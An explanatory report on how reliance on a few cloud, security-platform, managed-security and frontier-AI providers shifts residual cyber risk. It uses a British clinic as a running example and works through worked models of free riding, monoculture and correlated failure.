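# Who carries the remaining risk when a few providers supply AI-era cyber defence

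## Residual risk and the few providers that supply cyber defence

Cyber defence is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from intruders and faults. Few organisations do all of it themselves. Most rent computing from a cloud company, buy security software from another firm, and often pay a third to watch for trouble at night. Since spring 2026 they have also been able to buy, or apply for, access to AI models that can find software flaws at large scale. In most of these markets, a few companies do much of the business. Their defences are often better than anything a customer could build, but no defence prevents every loss. Researchers disagree about how relying on a few providers affects the remaining losses. It may reduce them, concentrate them into rarer and larger disasters, or shift them to organisations that the big companies do not serve.

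### What residual risk is and who bears it

Residual risk is the loss that remains despite the defences in place, measured as expected loss and tail loss. Expected loss is the average loss per year, calculated by multiplying the cost of each kind of incident by its yearly chance and adding up the results. Tail loss is the loss in a rare, very bad year.

Suppose a private clinic in a British town has forty staff. It gets its email from Microsoft and its endpoint protection, the software that guards each computer, from the American security company CrowdStrike. A managed security provider, an outside firm, monitors its alerts and responds to them. Suppose that, despite these protections, intruders lock up the clinic's records in two years out of every hundred, costing £500,000 each time, and a lesser mishap costs £2,000 every other year. The expected loss is 0.02 × £500,000 + 0.5 × £2,000,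 or £11,000 a year, but a one-in-a-hundred year would cost about £500,000. Setting aside £11,000 a year would cover the clinic's losses on average, but one year's contribution would pay for only a small part of a major attack.

The clinic bears only part of that half million. The provider whose product failed may refund fees, fight lawsuits and lose customers. The clinic, as the customer, pays for the recovery and loses a week or more of appointments. Some of the harm falls on outsiders who have no contract with the provider, such as patients whose scan results come late and the hospital across town that takes the overflow. An insurer pays what the policy covers, and the state sometimes pays too, for example when a public hospital treats patients the clinic cannot.

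Contracts allow money to move between the provider, the clinic and the insurer. The patients have no contract with CrowdStrike, and a patient whose diagnosis comes late bears the harm no matter who pays. These contracts also leave out unserved organisations, meaning those that cannot get, afford, staff or lawfully use the defences that large organisations have. For example, a two-person physiotherapy practice next door to the clinic has no monitoring, so if it loses its records, it has no provider to claim against.

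### Four layers of supply

A provider is a company that supplies defence, or the infrastructure defence runs on, to many organisations. The clinic depends on providers at four layers, though it may deal directly with only two or three of them.

| Layer | What the clinic gets from it | Some of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | The computers on which its email and records run | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
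| Security platforms | Logins, endpoint protection, control of network access | Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks |
| Managed security providers | People and software that watch for attacks and respond | Red Canary and many others |
| Frontier models | Flaws found and fixed in the software it uses | Anthropic, OpenAI |

The best data on market concentration is for the cloud layer. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61%. These figures come from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group and were reported by Haranas in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three companies' combined share at 63% in 2025, 62% in 2024 and 61% in 2023. Their share is therefore about the same as in 2023, though the market is now two and a half times as large.

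The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. Synergy's rounded shares give about 1,350 for the world cloud market, below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. But the world figure includes Chinese companies that a British clinic is unlikely to use. In the UK market for rented computing infrastructure, Microsoft and AWS each hold roughly 40% and Google around 10%, according to figures from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, reported in National Technology News' *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft software while AWS avoids designation*. Those three shares alone give an index of 3,300, so the clinic's choice is a good deal narrower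 than the global figures suggest.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", a legal label that lets it set rules for a firm with entrenched market power. In early 2026 the regulator chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead, but not AWS. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reported that both companies had agreed to change their fees for moving data out and the way their products work with others.

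Market share is harder to measure for security platforms, because each one is a bundle of security or cloud functions that a customer buys from one provider and runs from one control system. The best official figure is a count of users. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) put the UK organisational users of Microsoft's Enterprise Mobility and Security suite at 20 to 30 million in the 2025 financial year, with UK revenue of $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The count doesn't show market share, since some of those people may work on machines that another firm's product guards. But the same document estimated that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's products for their daily work, so the security suite seems to be in use nearly everywhere that Microsoft's email and operating system are.

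On 16 October 2026 the regulator proposed giving Microsoft the status for PC operating systems, office software, security software, server operating systems and databases. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, traced the concern to barriers that customers face when switching, including commercial practices and the advantages Microsoft gets from integrating its own products. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). This matters to the clinic because it already uses Microsoft for email and logins. If it replaced CrowdStrike with Microsoft's Defender to save money, one company would supply nearly everything except the people watching the alerts.

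Large technology companies are building rival security bundles through acquisitions. The networking company Cisco completed its $28 billion purchase of Splunk, which makes software for analysing security records, in March 2024. A year later Google agreed to buy the cloud security firm Wiz for $32 billion. FTI Consulting's *Platforms, AI and Concentration* (2026) treats the two deals as part of one trend, in which customers converge on fewer platforms and risk becomes concentrated in them.

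The largest deal came on 23 November 2026, when CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, explained that CrowdStrike's software monitors what happens on a device or in a cloud application, while Zscaler's controls what that device or application may connect to. CrowdStrike plans to merge the two products' records and sell both products under a single contract, which would help it reach about 8,000 Zscaler customers that buy nothing from it today. Its chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, told Otto, "We want to be the operating system of security," and said that customers would remain free to use other vendors.

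Alspach (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* that CrowdStrike and Zscaler expect to start out with more than $10 billion a year in combined subscription revenue. Alspach expected the merger to sharpen competition with Palo Alto Networks, which may be right, since three or four full bundles could compete harder on price than a dozen single-purpose tools. But a customer that buys one of the bundles relies on fewer separate companies for its defence than before. Zscaler's shareholders and the regulators still have to approve the deal, which the companies expect to close between August 2027 and January 2028.

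There are many managed security providers, but the market is less open than their number suggests if they rely on the same few products. FTI Consulting, an advisory firm, argued that platform consolidation forces these providers to support fewer tools and build their services around a few dominant products. This is the firm's interpretation of the market, not a measurement, but the commercial logic is easy to follow, since an analyst who knows one console well can look after more customers than one who has to use six.

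Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are the newest layer. They matter for defence because a strong model can find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use, and write patches, the software changes that remove them. Speed matters because attackers look for the same flaws, and are sometimes already using one when it becomes public, which is called a zero-day. Revenue shares would be of little use for this layer, since the question is which companies have a strong enough model and whom they allow to use it.

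The layers are also becoming less distinct. Synergy's ranking of cloud companies for the third quarter of 2026 included Anthropic for the first time, with 2% of the market, and SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, with 3%. CrowdStrike announced in November that it was buying two AI security companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode.

### Hidden concentration

Suppose ten managed security providers split a national market evenly. Each has a 10% share, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,000, and the clinic can choose among ten firms. If seven of those firms run their service on one endpoint platform and the other three use a rival's, the platform shares are 70% and 30%, and the index for platforms is 4,900 + 900 = 5,800. The clinic and the dentist down the road can then hire different monitoring firms and still have the same software on every computer. Neither is likely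 to know this, because a customer's contract usually names only the firm it pays.

In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same product, so one fault affects all of them. The shared platform is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. This leads to correlated failures, which tend to happen together because they share a cause. The risk is systemic if a failure spreads or repeats until it impairs a whole sector or economy. Insurers call their exposure to many claims from one event accumulation. The usual example of a shared fault is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which hit about 8.5 million Windows computers.

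Red Canary, a managed security provider, shows how a series of deals could put a security product and the outside firm checking it under one owner. Zscaler bought Red Canary, presenting the purchase as a way to join its own network products to a specialist in detecting attacks on devices, logins, networks and cloud systems. Zscaler (2025) then announced in August 2025 that the two would help customers move from older endpoint products to CrowdStrike's Falcon platform. CrowdStrike was "a preferred partner", so not all of Red Canary's customers were moving to Falcon. If CrowdStrike now completes its purchase of Zscaler, it will also own Red Canary, and a clinic that hired Red Canary as an outside check on Falcon would be relying on one company for both.

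Security products from different vendors can also depend on the same developer's AI models. OpenAI runs a partner scheme called the Daybreak Defense Network, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) listed more than 35 partner products and partner-operated services that use its cyber models. A buyer comparing several of them sees different brands, prices and dashboards, but they all use OpenAI's models.

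### Access to the strongest cyber models

Anyone can buy a cloud account or an endpoint licence, but the developers of the strongest cyber models have decided who may use them. They have done so because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 invited partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they used the model to scan their own code for vulnerabilities. On 2 June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before it got access. The common criterion was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners Anthropic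 estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

By that test the clinic would never qualify, but the companies that write its software might. The clinic would then benefit from the patches they ship, though how far such benefits spread is disputed. Anthropic itself thought too few organisations had access. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and 200 partners are at most a thousandth of that. It held back a general release because, as of June, it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that had them. In the meantime it sold Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on its public models, and planned to widen a Cyber Verification Program that would grant stronger capabilities for specific defensive tasks.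 It also expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, so such models might not stay scarce.

By the autumn Anthropic had moved from a single restricted model to a pair, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The clinic can therefore now use the underlying model for ordinary work, but Anthropic still decides case by case who gets access to its full cyber abilities.

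OpenAI limits access to its specialised cyber models within a broader programme, Daybreak, which it launched earlier in 2026 for verified defenders in the public and private sectors doing authorised work. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive tasks. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive and technically demanding work. On 3 September OpenAI reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. This count is not directly comparable with Glasswing's, which is about a tenth as large, because it mixes organisations with workspaces and combines Blue and Red. The number of organisations with the specialised models could therefore be much smaller than 2,000.

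In the same announcement, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed to see used within six months. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, first in the United States and later in partner countries. A private clinic in Britain is not an obvious candidate, and approval would not help it much, since reviewing code is not the job of any of its forty staff. The models are more likely to reach the clinic inside a product, through its monitoring firm or one of the 35 partner offerings, in which case it may not know whose model it is relying on.

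## The argument that a few large providers make everyone safer

The clinic may never learn whose model checked its software, but AI developers and security vendors argue that a few large providers can defend thousands of small customers far better than those customers could defend themselves. Security economics partly supports this argument, though not for every kind of attack.

### Sharing costs and warnings

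Much of the cost of defence is the same whether it protects one organisation or a thousand. An analyst works perhaps 37 of the 168 hours in a week, so watching the clinic's alerts around the clock takes five people, with little slack for holidays. At £50,000 each, they would cost £250,000 a year, more than twenty times the clinic's expected loss of £11,000. A managed security provider that shares those five analysts among 500 clinics would need £500 a year from each. The actual saving is smaller because each clinic adds alerts to check. But no clinic with forty staff would hire five analysts, so without a shared service it would have no round-the-clock monitoring.

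Platform vendors make a similar case about tools. IBM (2025) and Palo Alto Networks surveyed 1,000 executives in 18 countries, whose organisations used an average of 83 security products from 29 vendors. Organisations that had consolidated onto platforms identified incidents an average of 72 days sooner and contained them 84 days sooner. Those are large gaps, but Palo Alto Networks sells platforms and IBM is its partner. The survey also compared different companies, so the gaps may arise because well-run companies both buy fewer products and spot intruders faster.

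Researchers who do not sell security platforms have heard customers describe some of the same benefits. *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk* (Pell, Burley and Siers, 2026) discusses focus groups and interviews with 15 senior security and technology leaders. They said that having fewer vendors gave them one dashboard, automatic sharing of threat information, simpler patching and staff who knew one system deeply. Having too many could produce a "Frankenstein effect", in which uncoordinated patches leave inconsistent rules and gaps in configuration. However, their priority was being able to recover from a failure, not concentration for its own sake, and they warned that a short vendor list can hide complexity without removing it.

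A large provider can also learn from an attack on one customer and protect the rest. Suppose criminals try the same new trick on 1,000 clinics, one after another, and any provider that has seen it once can block it for its other customers before the next attack. If 100 small providers guard ten clinics each and don't share what they learn, the trick works once against each provider, so 100 clinics are breached. Only two clinics are breached if two providers guard 500 each.

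Microsoft has an unusually wide view of attacks. Its systems collect more than 100 trillion records, or signals, a day and block about 4.5 million new malware attempts, according to *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* (Strazdina, 2025). A year later, Microsoft (2026) called sharing and correlating threat information one of the most powerful strategic choices a defender controls. An attack may leave traces in email, login records and a laptop that look harmless separately. That is a reason for one customer to connect its own defences, while the example of the 1,000 clinics is a reason for many customers to share a provider.

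The advantage disappears if the criminals hit all 1,000 clinics in the same hour, because nobody gets a warning. Competing providers can also share threat information without merging. In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center passes such information to thousands of public bodies, including hospitals and schools. OpenAI has begun a pilot with the center to train defenders in local government and water systems. Early warning is therefore a better argument for sharing information than for having few providers.

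### Scarce experts and fixes at the source

Even organisations with money can't always get good defence, because few people can do the hardest parts of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) blamed this shortage for flaws that go unnoticed for years. One example was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free component that many programs use to play video. Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw after automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, described advanced security as a luxury that only organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams had enjoyed. Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, meaning code that anyone may use and change.

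A provider that employs fifty such experts can build their knowledge into a product that thousands of organisations use, and AI could make that knowledge go further. In Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Microsoft's cybersecurity chief, Igor Tsyganskiy, described a new phase in which human capacity no longer limits security work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how this could reach ordinary customers. Security firms and consultancies, including CrowdStrike, Accenture and NCC Group, use the models on their customers' behalf, so customers don't need their own cyber AI programmes. The partner keeps the access to the model and reviews the findings with the customer before anyone acts on them.

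The providers' most far-reaching argument concerns shared code. A flaw in a component like FFmpeg is present in every product that includes the vulnerable version. If the component's maintainers fix it once, everyone who installs the corrected version is safe from that flaw, and users don't each have to find it and work around it. OpenAI estimates that 70–90% of modern software relies on open-source code, much of it maintained by small teams with little time or funding. Anthropic chose its first partners because their systems made up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", and in a May progress report on *Project Glasswing* the company argued that fixing their code lowers the risk for billions of end users.

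OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. V8 speeds up that code by leaving out safety checks that seem unnecessary, but it wrongly skipped one when converting values to whole numbers. A missing value could then become a huge number. If a program used that number as a position in a list, V8 might treat that position as valid, letting an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find this flaw and another that let an attacker get past one of V8's internal barriers. They confirmed both and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. If the clinic's receptionist uses Chrome, that fix protects her computer even if nobody at the clinic knows about V8.

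Both developers have since begun offering this kind of help to open-source projects. In October Anthropic (2026) launched a free service that regularly scans projects with its strongest models. OpenAI is working with the security firm Trail of Bits on 65 projects, where experts check the models' findings and help write patches. Neither effort requires the wider security market to be concentrated. Zemlin welcomed Project Glasswing but also wanted the best tools spread evenly, rather than held by the few organisations with the money and staff.

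### Varian's three cases

How far these benefits go depends on the kind of attack, and a model by the economist Hal Varian shows why. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treated security as a public good, which benefits everyone who depends on it whether or not they paid. Each firm chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and gains a value v if the system holds. Firm i's expected payoff is:

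P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

F is the combined defence, and P(F) is the chance that the system holds. More defence raises that chance, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Varian's three cases differ in how the firms' efforts combine. With three firms, the formulas are:

- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) uses a medieval city to illustrate three ways security can depend on individual effort. If each family guards one stretch of the wall during a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. If two champions settle the war in single combat, it depends on the city's best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort.

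Suppose the three firms are the clinic, a chain of dentists and the company whose booking software they both use. The firms put in nine units of effort between them, and the chance of a break-in is 1/(1 + F). The table shows that chance for three ways of dividing the effort.

| Effort by clinic, dentists and software company | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
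| 1, 1, 7 | 10% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0, 0, 9 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Concentrating the work in the software company helps most under best shot, where it cuts the chance of a break-in from 25% to 10%. It makes no difference under total effort. Under weakest link it badly weakens security, because it leaves the clinic and the dentists with no defence.

Finding and fixing flaws in source code is close to a best-shot problem, since one sufficiently skilled searcher can find a flaw and one correction serves every user. Anderson and Moore classed vulnerability testing as a total-effort problem, which fits when many ordinary testers each catch different faults. The FFmpeg flaw looks more like a best-shot case, because weaker tools had missed it in five million passes.

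Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password, is much closer to a weakest-link problem. If each of the clinic's forty staff has a 99% chance of recognising a fake login page, the chance that all forty recognise it is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. An attacker who tries everyone therefore has about a one-in-three chance of getting a password. Unpatched devices work the same way, since an intruder needs only one.

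Varian also worked out how much effort each firm would choose. Suppose a unit of effort costs £10,000, and keeping the booking system secure is worth £40,000 to the clinic, £160,000 to the dentists and £1 million to the software company. Acting alone, each firm would add effort until any more was not worth the cost. With this formula, it would stop at √(v/c) − 1, which is one unit for the clinic, three for the dentists and nine for the company. Under total effort or best shot, the company therefore does all the work and the other two free ride. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) described a similar result for networks of firms, where there is always an equilibrium in which specialists exert full effort and the other firms free ride.

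Free riding supports the case for large providers here. If the same £1.2 million of value were split equally among the three firms, none would want to go beyond 5.3 units, and the chance of a break-in would be 16% instead of 10%. The big company does more because it has more to lose. It still does slightly less than the ten or so units that would be best for all three firms together, because it ignores what the clinic and the dentists would gain.

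This depends on the company bearing the loss. If its contracts limited its loss from a break-in to £160,000, it would want only three units, and the risk would rise to 25%. Anderson and Moore gave an example from banking, where American banks generally had to refund disputed card transactions, while British banks mostly got away with blaming the customer. British banks nonetheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore thought this was because staff grew careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

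In the weakest-link case, no firm gains from defending itself better than the clinic does, so all three settle at one unit of defence and the risk of a break-in is 50%. The company would be better off paying to raise the clinic's defence. Two more units for the clinic would cost it £20,000, the dentists would choose to match them, and the company would spend another £20,000 on its own defence. The risk would fall from 50% to 25%, which is worth £250,000 to the company.

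### Getting patches installed

A patch protects only those who install it, so a flaw found by the most capable defender can still be exploited in the systems that are slowest to patch. The providers accept this. OpenAI wrote that "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization", and Anthropic described a long lag from the discovery of a flaw to the release of a patch and its wide installation. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, noted that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. Publishing a patch can even increase the risk to those who delay installing it, because attackers often work out the flaw from the patch, as Anderson and Moore pointed out.

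Many of the new findings also still lack a patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 marked as fixed out of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported. Anthropic conceded in October that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

The providers' main reply is to stop relying on customers to install updates. Anthropic urged software developers to make updates as easy as possible to install and to press users of versions with known flaws to update. A managed security provider can install the updates itself. Some providers can also protect a customer that has not yet patched. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* listed a Cloudflare service that combines live web traffic with analysis by OpenAI's models to suggest patches and block attacks in Cloudflare's network before they reach the customer. In Varian's terms, the provider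 supplies the effort that the weakest firm would not.

Managed services reach only those who pay for them, which leaves out the physiotherapists next door. Automatic updates do reach them, since a browser or phone can update itself without a security contract. But neither helps much if the clinic's ultrasound machine runs an old version of Windows that its maker no longer updates. The clinic then has to rely on precautions that don't need a patch, such as keeping the machine off the internet.

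Automatic updates also remove the delay during which a careful customer might notice a fault, so a bad update can spread as quickly as a good one, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

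## The argument that shared defences make separate failures happen together

Critics of software concentration had warned about shared faults for two decades before the CrowdStrike update, though they mostly had attackers in mind, not a supplier's mistake. They can accept that a large provider fails less often than its customers would on their own and still worry that the remaining failures will happen all at once.

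### From operating systems to banks

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the argument against Microsoft. Seven security specialists wrote it, and its publisher was a trade body that had long pressed regulators to act against the company. Windows then made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), could spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

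Geer and colleagues separated two ways of preparing for failure, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means keeping a spare. If a clinic keeps a copy of its booking system on a second server, it survives a burnt-out disk, because two disks rarely fail on the same day. But a worm that can break into one server can break into an identical one. To survive that kind of failure, the clinic needs diversity, meaning a second server that runs different software.

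In *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), Dan Geer and his colleagues did not expect customers to diversify unprompted, because Microsoft tied its applications closely to its operating system and anyone who exchanged Office documents with others needed Office too. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also argued that the company that locks customers in should answer for a wholesale failure, and that the cost of the failure depends on "what remains operational" afterwards. They wrote that the same reasoning would apply to any company with similar dominance. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

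The financial crisis that began in 2007 led researchers to apply the argument to banking too. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), by Haldane, an economist at the Bank of England, and May, an Oxford ecologist, describes a very simple model with N banks and N kinds of asset. Each asset has a small, independent chance ε of losing so much value that a bank holding only that asset would fail. If every bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε, and all of them fail together with probability εᴺ. If every bank spreads its money evenly over all the assets, the banks become identical, so if one fails they all fail, and the probability of this is Nᴺεᴺ/N!.

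With five banks and ε at 1%, spreading the money cuts each bank's chance of failure from one in a hundred to about 2.6 in a billion. But the chance that all five fail together rises 26-fold, from one in ten billion to the same 2.6 in a billion. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) use "Regulator's Dilemma" for this conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of the system.

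However, these numbers are a weak case against sharing. A total collapse would have to cost about 20 million times as much as one bank's failure before spreading risk did more harm than good. Haldane and May wrote that more realistic versions of the model give results in the same direction, but the size of the effect depends on how much safer each bank becomes and on what a joint failure costs.

Haldane and May traced two ways in which one bank's failure hurts others. If the bank cannot repay its loans, its creditors split the loss, so the shock weakens as it spreads. If it has to sell assets in a hurry, their price falls for every other bank that holds them. In their model, prices fall in proportion to the number of failing banks, so this shock strengthens as it spreads. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets and make them more stable* quoted the two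 on how banks' balance sheets and risk management systems had become increasingly alike. Shared security software is a close parallel to those similar risk management systems.

### Why sensible choices can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared tool can do harm even without a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a commercial algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

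Suppose the average quality of a firm's hire is 10 if both firms use staff and 9.5 if both use the algorithm. If only one firm uses the algorithm, it gets 10.5 and its rival gets 9.4. A firm therefore does better with the algorithm whether its rival uses staff (10.5 instead of 10) or the algorithm (9.5 instead of 9.4). Both firms adopt it and end up with 9.5 instead of 10. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of staff accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this pattern.

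The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker rival leaves better people behind. Under the first condition, the second firm would rather use an independent, equally accurate ranking than take the second name on its rival's list, but it can't do so if both firms use the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan likened the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

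Clinics do not compete for protection as firms compete for a candidate, so this mechanism does not transfer directly. A clinic's choice of provider can still hurt other clinics if it makes more of them fail at the same time. Writing about banks, VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* argued that diversity benefits other banks as well as the one that provides it, so there is too little of it. The same article held that a lack of diversity does not by itself justify regulation.

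### A thousand organisations and one provider

Suppose 1,000 organisations defend themselves separately, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, independently of the others. Now suppose instead that they all rely on one provider, which fails in 0.5% of years and causes a serious failure at every organisation when it does.

| | Separate defences | Shared provider |
|---|---|---|
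| Chance that a given organisation fails | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average failures a year | 10 | 5 |
| Failures in a one-in-100 year | about 18 | 0 |
| Failures in a one-in-250 year | about 19 | 1,000 |

Joining the shared provider halves each organisation's risk. If a failure costs £100,000, the combined expected loss drops from £1 million a year to £500,000. But the loss in a one-in-250 year rises from about £1.9 million to £100 million. A planner who looked only as far as the one-in-100 year would see no losses under the shared provider, because it fails only once in 200 years.

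A planner who cared only about the average would still choose the shared provider, and would be right if 1,000 failures at once cost exactly 1,000 times as much as one. They may cost more. Let L be the cost of one failure on its own, and let the total cost of k simultaneous failures be:

Lk(1 + bk/1000)

The number b measures how much worse a failure becomes when others fail too. If b is 0, a victim loses the same amount however many others fail. If b is 1, each victim loses 2L when all 1,000 fail.

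With separate defences, the expected cost depends on the average of k, which is 10, and the average of k². The average of k² is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 9.9 + 100 = 109.9. The expected cost is therefore L(10 + 0.1099b). With the shared provider, k is 1,000 in 0.5% of years and zero otherwise, so the expected cost is 0.005 × 1,000 × L(1 + b), or L(5 + 5b). The two costs are equal when 5 = 4.89b, so b is about 1.02. Sharing loses its advantage once a total failure roughly doubles each victim's loss, because the provider is only twice as reliable as its customers were.

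A shortage of repair staff could easily push b that high. Suppose L is the cost of closing for one week, and repair firms can restore R of the 1,000 organisations each week. If k fail together, the average victim waits an extra k/(2R) weeks, which makes b equal to 500/R. Sharing is then cheaper only if the repair firms can restore more than about 490 organisations a week. If they can restore only 50, b is 10, and the shared provider costs about five times as much as separate defences.

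The second reason is the loss of substitutes. If ten of 1,000 clinics close, the others can see their patients, but if all of them close, the patients have no other clinic to go to, and the hospital across town may use the same provider.

Some joint failures are cheap, though. If the provider can repair every customer remotely with one correction, there is no queue and b may be close to zero. The break-even also shifts when the assumptions change:

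| Change to the example | Average failures a year | Failures in a one-in-250 year | Sharing stops paying when b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1,000 | 1.02 |
| Two providers serve 500 each and fail independently | 5 | 500 | 2.1 |
| A failure reaches only half the customers | 2.5 | 500 | 6.6 |
| The provider fails in 0.1% of years | 1 | 0 | 10.1 |

Geer and colleagues' 50% cap corresponds to the row with two providers. It leaves average failures unchanged and halves the size of a disaster, but makes disasters twice as common. A single provider could do better by containing its own failures, for instance by stopping a bad update after half its customers have received it. In *Banking as an ecosystem*, Collins highlighted a similar idea from Haldane and May, who suggested dividing the financial system into modules to prevent cascades.

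The formula also shows that organisations can each make a sensible choice and together lose more than they need to. Suppose b is 1 and each organisation minimises its own expected loss. Even when the other 999 have joined, the last organisation gains slightly by joining too, because it expects to lose 0.01L a year with the provider and 0.01006L without. So all 1,000 join, and their combined expected loss is 10L a year, almost what it was before anyone joined. If half had kept separate defences, it would have been 8.8L. The loss is higher when all join because each organisation considers its own lower chance of failure and ignores the longer repair queue it creates for everyone else.

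Still, 10L is only about 14% more than 8.8L, and in this example free choice never does worse than that. At higher values of b, organisations stop joining once the provider no longer lowers their own expected loss. But that safeguard works only if they bear the loss, know how many others depend on the provider and can leave. If all 1,000 are locked in when b is 5, they lose 30L a year, against about 10.5L with separate defences. The lock-in that Geer and colleagues complained about therefore does much more damage here than the popularity of a good product.

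### Computers are not potatoes

The word monoculture comes from farming, where a single blight can destroy a crop of identical plants. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found three flaws in the comparison, which he set out in *Software Monoculture* (2010). First, computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, running two systems takes more money and expertise than running one. Third, two systems are little better than one, whereas South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato. Schneier still thought monoculture dangerous, but considered it more important to protect the systems already in place.

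The point about differences between computers matters a great deal in the example, where a failure that reaches only half the customers raises the break-even from 1.02 to 6.6. It is weaker when customers share a security provider, because the provider's updates enter through a channel that every customer has opened, whereas a worm has to get past each organisation's firewall.

The point about cost applies mainly inside one organisation. In *Monoculture*, a 2003 debate with Geer, Dave Aucsmith observed that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as it can just to keep one defect from grounding its whole fleet. It standardises to save on buying, running and maintaining its aircraft. That makes sense for the airline, but if its fleet is grounded, its passengers can rebook only if other airlines fly something else. Likewise, the clinic can save money by running a single security product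 while the dentist down the road runs a different one.

Birman and Schneider (2009), two computer scientists at Cornell University, thought the usual warning about monocultures was misleading. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, they argued that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. In 2007 they had run a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. In the workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Schneider (2008) divided attacks into three classes.

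Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up. Experts can perfect one locked-down configuration, but if every machine is set up differently, some will almost certainly be set up wrong. This is an argument for large providers, since a clinic with no security staff is likely to make such mistakes. The workshop's experts believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind, although they had no data to confirm it.

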